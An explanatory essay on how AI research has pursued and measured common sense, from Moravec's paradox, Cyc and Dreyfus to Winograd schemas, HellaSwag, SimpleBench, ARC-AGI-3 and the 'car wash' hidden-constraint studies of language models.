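In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and they now work so well that we don't notice how much they involve. Abstract reasoning is very recent, so we do it slowly and badly, and wrongly assume that the tasks themselves are hard.

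The evolutionary explanation fits seeing and walking fairly well, but it is less convincing for the rest of common sense. Humans did not evolve to follow restaurant customs such as tipping, yet it was still hard to write programs that could deal with restaurants. Language is also recent by evolutionary standards, and programmers struggled with it for decades. People may also have picked the examples that seem paradoxical and overlooked tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices.

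One explanation is that people learn most everyday knowledge without ever putting it into words. A programmer can write down all the rules of draughts, which fit on a page, but nobody has a similar list of what people know about playpens.

### Cyc: writing it all down

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who had taught at Stanford, decided that someone had to write everyday knowledge down, however much of it there was. In 1984 he started the Cyc project (the name comes from "encyclopedia") at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas.

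In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) aimed first to address the brittleness of expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These programs could be impressive within their specialty, but a medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Lenat and his colleagues argued that people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge, which these programs lacked. They planned to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. Then 10 to 50 people would add the other 30,000 or so, each time copying and editing the closest existing entry. The entry for Britannia metal, for example, might start as a copy of the one for pewter. The team expected most of the necessary common sense to turn up in the first few hundred articles.

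The first article the team tried to encode was about coke, the fuel, which the encyclopedia described as hard, grey and porous. They made an entry with a slot for each property and wrote "high" under hardness. They soon noticed that coke is hard compared with coal but not with steel or diamonds, so they had to replace the slot with one for relative hardness. A sentence about grebes having small wings was even harder to encode, because the team found six things it could mean, including small in absolute terms, small for a water bird, and small for the size of the grebe.

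Next they wrote down what the coke article assumed readers knew: if you break a piece of coke in half, you have two pieces of coke; fuel gets used up; and nobody would make coke out of coal unless the coke was worth more to them. Each of these facts relied on others, and the team worried that the chain would never end, but they reported that it ended fairly quickly in basic facts about human motives, economics and everyday physics.

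Over time the unstated facts became the main business of the project. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples of what his staff were entering by then:

- People who are asleep are not eating.
- A person's nose is normally visible to others, and the heart is not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Cyc's staff wrote everyday facts in a logical language. The fact that people don't eat while asleep might become "for every x and t, if x is asleep at time t, then x is not eating at time t". Most entries were true only by default and were tied to contexts. For example, the rule that people's noses are visible fails in the dark, and the rule that their hearts are not visible fails during surgery. The staff avoided numerical probabilities because dozens of people would have had to make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, Cyc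 collected arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them.

Lenat called the people who did this "ontological engineers". Many had degrees in philosophy, and the company also hired chemists, botanists and theologians. Lenat later estimated that entering a single rule took over an hour on average, including the discussion beforehand and the testing afterwards.

### How big Cyc became, and what people did with it

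In 1995 Cyc had about a million handwritten assertions, which had taken a hundred person-years. By 2017 it had over 24 million, and the total later reached about 30 million, after roughly 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending. Lenat warned against reading too much into such counts, because a higher one could just mean that the rules were written less efficiently. For example, Cyc included a thousand occupations, and the staff wrote one general rule that different occupations seldom overlap instead of a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

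At the end of 1994 the project became a company, Cycorp, which supported itself with contracts. An early prototype searched databases for impossible entries, such as employees recorded as hired before they were born. Cycorp built a terrorism database for the American government. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped turn doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches, and Lenat said that 95% of the assertions it used for this were already in Cyc. If so, the general knowledge was reusable, as the project had intended. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported a new commercial push, and described Cyc as containing facts such as that an apple falls if you let go of it.

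These jobs were useful, but conventional software from other companies did similar work. None of the jobs required general reasoning about everyday life, and Cyc never became capable of it.

### Why Cyc did not become a general reasoner

Lenat meant his staff to write only enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to start learning the rest by reading, and later by doing its own experiments. He compared the handwritten knowledge to the water used to prime a pump. Until Cyc could read, it could grow only as fast as people could type in what it needed. In 1995 Lenat thought Cyc was close to learning by reading, but Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still had a chapter called "Natural Language Understanding: The Next Frontier".

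The reasoning was also slow. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) uses two sentences to show that everyday language needs a rich logic. "Every Swede has a king" means that one person is king of all Swedes, while "Every Swede has a mother" means that each Swede has a mother, usually a different one. A simple table of facts cannot express this difference, but a logic that can express everything people say takes far too long to search. Cyc's builders gave up on finding every valid conclusion and wrote over a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each quick at one kind of problem. They eventually switched off the most general module because Cyc ran faster without it. This was sensible engineering, but it turned the general reasoner into a large collection of narrow ones.

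Cyc's knowledge also had gaps. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried the system in 1994. According to a mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, it contained the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink. This is a second-hand account of an early version. The staff could have added the missing fact in an afternoon, but nobody could list the other gaps in advance.

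Lenat admitted in 1995 that he had known the odds were poor, and said he saw no alternative. Near the end of his life he still thought trustworthy AI would need something like Cyc. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were much more sympathetic to the approach, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation, so outsiders could not tell what Cyc could do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed nature may be why it had so little influence on other researchers. Wolfram never managed to use Cyc himself, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) he called it a "magnificent experiment" and thought it showed that logic alone was not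 enough.

Secrecy made Cyc hard to judge, but it probably doesn't explain why Cyc failed to learn by reading, since Cycorp's own staff had full access and couldn't make it do so either. The more basic problem was Lenat's assumption that a machine can learn only at the edge of what it already knows, and that someone therefore has to supply a large stock of knowledge by hand first. In one of his examples, Mary pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that the kettle heated the water. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, which was true of the statistics available in 1995.

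Other projects tried cheaper ways to collect the same kind of knowledge. ConceptNet, which grew out of a project at MIT, turned sentences from internet volunteers into links such as "knife, used for, cutting". In 2019, researchers trained a language model called COMET on such collections so that it could write new entries. By then, much of the knowledge came from the model's earlier training on text, and developers soon no longer needed the collections.

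### Dreyfus: knowing how is not a list of facts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had argued since the 1960s that projects like Lenat's would fail however many people worked on them. We can sit on chairs, stools, deckchairs and rocking chairs without consulting facts about them. We know how far to stand from someone during a conversation, closer to a friend or further away if we have a cold, without having learned a rule. Dreyfus thought that most of common sense was know-how of this kind, which a list of facts would at best describe from outside.

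Dreyfus also argued that longer lists would not help. Suppose the robot from the frame problem takes the cup out of the cupboard. It matters that the cup is now free to fill if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. The programmer can add rules for which facts matter in which context, but then the robot has to recognise the context by picking out the relevant features of the situation, and which features are relevant depends on some wider context. Dreyfus saw no end to this regress as long as everything had to be an explicit fact or rule. He thought people avoid it because they are already involved in a situation, with a body, needs and a culture they grew up in.

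One reply is that people also miss relevant things all the time, so a robot with rough rules of thumb might do well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves open where the rules of thumb should draw the line. Lenat could answer that the coke article's regress did end. But it ended for a person who was looking at one article and deciding what was worth writing down, and the machine lacked that judgement.

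Language models are the best test of Dreyfus's argument so far, and they support about half of it. He was right that explicit facts were the wrong place to start. The models picked up everyday knowledge by learning to predict text, without anyone writing rules about restaurants or playpens. That knowledge is stored in billions of weights rather than in a list of sentences someone could read. When a model answers a question about a pen, no programmer has specified which facts are relevant.

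Dreyfus was less right about what would have to replace them. In the 1990s he took neural networks more seriously than logic programs, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without bodies and needs like ours. Language models have neither, yet the best ones got nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions right. A defender of Dreyfus can say that the models' common sense came from writers who had bodies. This is true, but it means that text can convey a great deal of know-how to a system without a body.

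The defender's better reply is that answering questions about a skill is different from having it. A language model can explain how to carry a full cup of tea upstairs, but a robot given that explanation may still spill the tea. Dreyfus's argument and Moravec's paradox are both most convincing for physical skills.

Lenat's approach had one advantage that training on text does not automatically provide. A logic program with the rule that suicide involves dying will apply that rule whenever its search reaches it, and can show the rule to anyone who asks. A language model may have learned the same thing from thousands of examples and still not use it. Lenat and Marcus reported that in 2023 ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then, when they asked whether Romeo dies, said that there was no way to know. Newer models rarely make such an obvious mistake.

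## How has common sense been tested, and what became of the tests?

ChatGPT's mistake about Romeo showed that a model could miss an obvious connection, but not how often it did. To measure that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most common sense benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score of a sample of people on the same questions. Since 2011 researchers have published a series of benchmarks that people found easy but on which machines at first scored poorly. The best models have now caught up with people on most of the well-known ones, and researchers disagree about how much that shows about the models' common sense.

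### Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of sentences like one that the computer scientist Terry Winograd had used in his 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if we change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, define a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguity that is resolved in opposite ways in each. The reader needs knowledge of the world to resolve it.

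Levesque used pairs of sentences to stop programs from guessing from word statistics. Suppose a program relies only on which words tend to appear near each other, and "violence" appears near "demonstrators" more often than near "councilmen". It will choose the demonstrators in both sentences and get one right and one wrong. Any method that ignores the word that changes between the sentences will score exactly 50%, the same as chance.

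A program could still get the answer from the word that changes, so Levesque also wanted the sentences to be "Google-proof", meaning that the answer couldn't be found by counting phrases on the web. "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" fails because "predators" appears with lions far more often than with zebras, so a program can get it right without working out who ate whom. Paul Trichelair and colleagues later judged that 13.5% of the schemas in the standard collection had this kind of weakness.

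Levesque offered his test as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. A machine can do well in a conversation by joking or changing the subject, but a Winograd schema has one right answer.

### The 2016 contest

The only official contest took place in New York in July 2016. Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, offered $25,000 to any program that scored at least 90% and came close to human performance on two tests. The first test had 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published stories and other texts. In one passage, a donkey wished that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". The second test used Winograd schemas, which take much longer to write, so the organisers saved it for programs that did well on the first.

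Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six programs. The best score was 58%, after a correction for unexpected punctuation in the question file that had affected some of the entries. The worst was 32%. Random guessing would have scored slightly below 50%, because some questions had more than two possible answers.

The organisers had checked that the material was easy for people. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* reports that 21 people, given 108 pronoun questions and 89 schemas, chose the intended answer 91% of the time. The organisers then kept only the questions on which people reliably agreed.

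### How language models passed

A language model estimates how likely a piece of text is, and researchers found a simple way to use that on Winograd schemas. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn:

- …because the city councilmen feared violence.
- …because the demonstrators feared violence.

The program picks the version the model rates as more likely. A search engine would be little help, since perhaps nobody had ever written either sentence, but a language model can generalise from the many sentences about officials, protests and permits it has learned from.

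The first score better than chance on the original collection came in 2018, when a program got 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, got 90.1% after extra training on similar questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems of this kind had passed 90% by 2019. Its title was a significant concession, because Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the paper, were prominent critics of the idea that such models had common sense.

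The language models of 2019 did not have general common sense. That October, GPT-2 was still failing Marcus's question about matches and logs. RoBERTa was a different model, but it had learned from text in a broadly similar way, and nobody showed that its skill with pronouns came with a wider understanding of fires or anything else. Levesque had wrongly expected that a program would need broad knowledge to pass the test.

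Some schemas also stayed difficult for a surprisingly long time. In one, somebody who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". In early 2025 most of the leading models in one comparison, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen. Pens are associated with ink, but the pen was already full of ink before the stirring, so "it" must refer to the coffee.

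### Answers that leak through the wording

The wrong answers in a multiple-choice test can differ from the right ones in ways that have nothing to do with common sense. This happened with SWAG, a benchmark that Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington published in 2018. Test-takers read the start of a scene from a video caption and chose which of four sentences came next. People had written the right ending, and a language model had written the wrong ones.

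Within months, Google's language model BERT was scoring over 86%, close to the human level. Zellers and colleagues then trained and tested BERT on the endings without the start of the scene. A system that isn't told what happened first should score about 25%, the same as guessing, but BERT scored 74.8%. It had apparently learned to recognise machine-written sentences, which took little knowledge of everyday life.

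HellaSwag, the replacement that Zellers and colleagues published in 2019, used a method called adversarial filtering to remove these clues:

1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each question.
2. The researchers train a detector, such as BERT, on some of the questions to tell the real endings from the machine-written ones.
3. They run the detector on the remaining questions, and replace the wrong endings it spots easily with others that it finds harder.
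4. They divide the questions differently, train a new detector, and repeat until the detector stops getting worse.

Finally, people check that the real ending is still clearly the best. On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT got 47.3%.

WinoGrande, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released the same year, applied a similar idea to Winograd schemas. Internet workers wrote roughly 44,000 questions, and the researchers removed those that a simple classifier could answer from associations between words. In one removed pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A program can match "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored" without any knowledge of how monkeys behave. People scored 94% on the filtered questions, and the best model about 79%.

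Filtering removes only the clues that a particular detector can use. A stronger model may find others, or may know more about everyday life, and the score alone can't be used to tell which. By March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 95.3% on HellaSwag. WinoGrande, the harder test, also became training material for the older one, and RoBERTa got its 90.1% on the original Winograd schemas after training on it.

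### SimpleBench

SimpleBench was an attempt to find everyday questions that much newer models would still get wrong. Its creator, Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, wrote on an early version of the benchmark's site in 2024 that English-speaking people could score over 90% and the best models less than 50%.

In one of the published questions, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third, and none in the fourth. She puts in an average of five a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. The test-taker has to say how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The most realistic answer is none, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg would melt the ice. Arithmetic alone gives 20, because five a minute for four minutes makes 20 cubes, and she adds the last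 11 of them at the start of the third minute.

The test has 213 questions with six options each, according to *SimpleBench*, a guide from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. The standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert at reasoning and always picks "the most realistic answer". That is a useful hint for the ice cube question, so the scores may slightly overstate how well models use their knowledge unprompted.

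The human baseline is 83.7%, the average of nine people.

| When | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro (OpenAI) | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 86.6% |

The scores up to November 2025 come from a copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark records, listed Fable 5's score when it took the lead from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 79.6%. Tabbit, a web browser company, published the September scores in its article *SimpleBench* (2026). The ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra got 83.6%, almost exactly the human score.

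The SimpleBench site used to have the subtitle "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". By 21 November 2026, its makers had crossed out "Still Surpasses" on the home page, along with the claim that people outperformed every model they had tested.

GPT-4o mini, the weakest model on the November 2025 leaderboard, scored 10.7%, while guessing among the six options would give about 16.7%. This is probably because the questions include tempting wrong answers, such as 20 ice cubes, and a model that only does the arithmetic will choose them more often than it would by guessing.

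The best score by a language model more than doubled in about two years, and language models came to answer these questions about as well as people. A common explanation in 2024 for the earlier scores was that language models could not do any better, because they "model language, not reality", as an article in Freethink put it, and cannot picture a scene as people can. They may still not picture anything, but that did not prevent the improvement.

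### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to try things, work out what each action does, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The games assume only very basic ideas, such as that objects exist and can move, so knowing about everyday things like frying pans doesn't help.

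Success on ARC-AGI-3 would be a different achievement from AlphaZero's, because the player gets neither the rules nor millions of practice games, and its score depends on how few actions it needs.

To get a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is a little tougher to match than a typical person's performance, because it leaves out anyone who got stuck.

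At the launch in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on 2 September. By mid-November, Google and Anthropic also had models above 97%, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. Smaller models were still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, although it had scored 61.3% on the previous version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2.

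The jump to 99.9% was partly due to a change in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its actions back. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in another harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the 99.9% with the much lower scores of GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, which changed two settings "to better match real-world performance", and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

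The harness that preserves reasoning is arguably the fairer comparison with human players, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Astra scored at least 96.7% in that harness, even at the lowest reasoning setting, and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard one. It could evidently work out the rules of nearly all the games, and lost most of its points when it had to decide what to write down. The standard harness is probably better for comparing Astra with the models of July, and Astra's best score there is still more than twice the record from six weeks earlier.

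At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called it the best model the organisation had tested. ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Working out an unfamiliar game shows that a system can learn quickly, but not that it can handle everyday situations, such as a friend starting to cry.

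### Had the models seen the answers?

The most common objection to a high score is contamination, meaning that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The councilmen sentence appears in hundreds of papers and web pages, usually with the answer next to it, so a model that gets it right today may only be repeating an answer from its training data.

Benchmark makers respond by keeping questions private. Most of SimpleBench is unpublished, and ARC Prize used a "semi-private" set for the scores above. This prevents accidental copying from the web, but it is imperfect because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company's computers.

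A better check is to write new questions after the model has finished training. OpenAI did this for a benchmark in a different field, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so we can't attribute the drops entirely to contamination.

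Developers can also train a model towards a test without seeing its questions, by producing thousands of questions like the published examples and training the model on those. The result still has some value, because people learn by practice too, and a model that has practised on enough varied questions may have acquired the skill the test was meant to measure. Researchers can find out by giving it a test that somebody else has built differently.

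The results are mixed. The best models did very well on the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues wrote at Google. They did worse on some questions about photographs in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a benchmark the company built with Scale AI. One question shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was too little space. Elorian's published examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

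### Nine people and some trick questions

The crossed-out claim on the SimpleBench site suggests that models have overtaken people, but nine people are too few to show it. According to Tabbit, each of them answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which makes about 225 answers. Even if we treat those as independent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048

or about five percentage points either way. The true average for people like these could easily be anywhere from 79% to 89%, and the real uncertainty is larger, because some people are better at such questions than others. Fable 5's 81.9% and Fable 5.1's 86.6% both fall inside that range. It is reasonable to say that the best models now do about as well as people on SimpleBench, but not that one of these models is below human level and the other above it. (The gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro is smaller still,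 at about one answer in 1,065.)

More funding can fix the problem of small samples. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and got a far more reliable baseline.

Another complaint is that SimpleBench consists partly of trick questions, as its makers acknowledge. People learn in school maths to ignore the melting of ice cubes in a problem about averages, so a model that answers 20 may only be following that convention. If people get one question in six wrong, the test also can't be measuring only what almost everybody knows.

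The reply is that everyday situations also mislead us about what matters. When someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner, the answer depends on a fact the question leaves out, which is that the car has to be there. A model that does the arithmetic in a cooking problem but forgets the heat has made a mistake worth knowing about, because the conventions of school maths wouldn't excuse a cook who did the same.

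Trick questions make a score hard to interpret, though. Philip looked for questions that models got wrong, so o1-preview's 41.7% means that someone searching for its weak spots could find plenty, not that it failed most everyday questions.

Some test questions are flawed. Researchers who rechecked several older benchmarks in 2025 found that, on most of them, wrong answer keys or badly written questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. Newer tests can have this problem too. Another of Elorian's examples asks from which side a traveller entered a landscape painting. The official answer is the bottom edge, and all three models got no credit for answering "the lower-left side".

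### The AI effect

People who are impressed by these results often complain that critics stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency known as the "AI effect". Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, noted that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said that it wasn't really thinking. Critics also stopped regarding skill at chess as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue.

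The complaint is partly fair for Winograd schemas. Levesque proposed them as a replacement for the Turing test, so he must have thought that passing would mean something. Once language models passed, many researchers decided that the test had been weak all along. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, for example, describes it as exploitable by systems without human-level intelligence.

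But people can have good reasons to change their minds about a test. Before 1997 it was reasonable to suspect that a program would need broad intelligence to beat Kasparov. Deep Blue beat him without it, which showed that chess at that level doesn't require broad intelligence. Similarly, BERT's score on SWAG with the start of each scene removed was direct evidence against the test, regardless of anyone's views about machines. Rejecting a test is suspicious when the critic's only reason is that a machine has passed it.

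It helps if test makers state in advance what a pass would show. ARC Prize did this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its caution in September was not an excuse made up afterwards. Critics should also admit that programs have become harder to defeat. In 2016 a short sentence about a donkey was enough to defeat most of them, but ten years later testers need private questions, photographs of library shelves, or people who are good at setting traps.

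Tests in many fields now quickly stop being useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI was progressing faster than the evaluations built to measure it. In mathematics, Epoch AI has responded by using problems that nobody has solved, so that the test remains useful after models reach the human level. Testers can't do the same for common sense, because they have to use questions that almost everyone can answer. Once a model gets nearly all such questions right, they can only look for rarer mistakes. Kelly and colleagues did this by checking whether models got the same elementary questions right every time.

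## Why does a model that knows a fact fail to use it?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four AI chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get the car washed. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The need for the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that determines the right answer.

The question spread quickly, and Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, put it to 53 of them. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that only 11 answered "drive" on the first attempt. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, and 33 were wrong every time.

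The models that failed probably knew the fact. In Jo (2026), *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking all 20 times it answered the question with the distance set at 100 metres. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations. The follow-up question was a strong hint, but the model still had to infer the right answer from it. In Opper's test, the same model wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose walking.

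### Distance against the constraint

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models leaned towards each answer. They used seven models with downloadable weights, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They added "Final:" after the question, read off the probability the model gave to each answer as the next word, and calculated

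s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. If a model gives "walk" 90% and "drive" 10%, the score is log 9, or about 2.2. This method gives exact numbers, but it measures the model's immediate answer, since the model cannot write out any reasoning first.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, with six wordings for each. Across all three errands, the six models got 9 of 108 prompts right, and the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

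Next, the researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near and driving makes sense if it is far. Four of the seven models show the pattern:

| Model | Coffee shop: score at 10 m | Car wash: score at 10 m | Coffee shop: first prefers driving at | Car wash: first prefers driving at |
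| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop scores, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but they were lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The models therefore took the need for the car into account, but only as one reason to drive, and at short distances the reason to walk outweighed it. If a model had treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash score would have been below zero at every distance, and the distance would have made no difference.

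(GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even from 100 kilometres away, so these immediate answers can be strange even when there is no hidden constraint.)

The researchers also replaced parts of the question to see which ones mattered. They blanked out the distance, made it vague ("not far from my home") or changed it to 100 kilometres, and made similar changes to the goal of getting the car washed. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction. This fits the other results but is weaker evidence, because the effect sizes depended heavily on the replacement text. Blanking out the goal also left the words "carwashing store" in the main version of the question, so a model could still guess why the person was going. The researchers base their conclusions on the distance test.

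### Right answers for the wrong reason

GPT-OSS-120B's coffee shop score suggests that it did not understand the question, even though it appears to be the one model that did. It only slightly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small effect from the car was enough to make it favour driving. In Opper's test, which had a different format, it answered "drive" only once in ten attempts.

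Wunderlich reports that Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on its first attempt, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. In the next ten attempts, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

To find out whether models were responding to the constraint, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes it. In one pair they changed "couch" to "lamp", which reverses the better choice because a couch is too heavy to carry. A model that always picks the cautious option, such as driving, is right only when the constraint applies. The researchers subtracted the share of cautious answers without the constraint from the share with it, so this model would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

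| | Cautious answer when the constraint applies | Cautious answer when it does not | Difference (before rounding) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figure is slightly inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which their human raters mostly agreed. Even so, the best of the ten models did about as well as people. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but applied a nonexistent one almost a fifth of the time. An ordinary test would not have revealed that error.

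Models still had trouble with questions like the original one, in which an object has to be at the destination. They answered these correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

The same problem affected GPT-5.4 when the researchers used it as a grader. They gave it a marking guide that mentioned the hidden constraint and had it grade answers to both versions of the questions. When the constraint did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. Studies that use a model to grade such answers can therefore make other models look much more overcautious than they are.

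### Telling the model to state the task

Jo tried to find out what kind of help Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed. Each condition had 20 trials:

| Added to the question | Answered "drive" |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The adviser role, plus facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway | 30% |
| The adviser role, plus an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
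| The role, the facts and the four steps | 95% |

None of the four steps is about cars, but they helped much more than the facts did. The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 successful answers the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model had written that the car needed to get there, it could use that in the rest of its answer.

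A follow-up, Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a ten-line prompt containing the same four steps, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo put the steps inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview coaching product, the model's score fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

The long prompt contained instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before it reasoned. In one conversation it wrote "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Answering before reasoning is therefore a plausible cause. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, and Jo tested only one such product, so the experiment doesn't show that long prompts in general have this effect.

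Another weakness of Jo's studies, shared by most tests of hidden constraints, is that every trial had the same right answer. The four steps may have helped the model notice the car, or they may have made it more likely to recommend driving in general. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three instructions, including one to break the goal into steps, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved the difference score, and the gain was just 0.04. They did not test Jo's exact prompt or Sonnet 4.5, and some of their models had little room to improve, so Jo's result may still be a real gain in reasoning. Jo could test this by asking the model whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, an errand that doesn't require the car.

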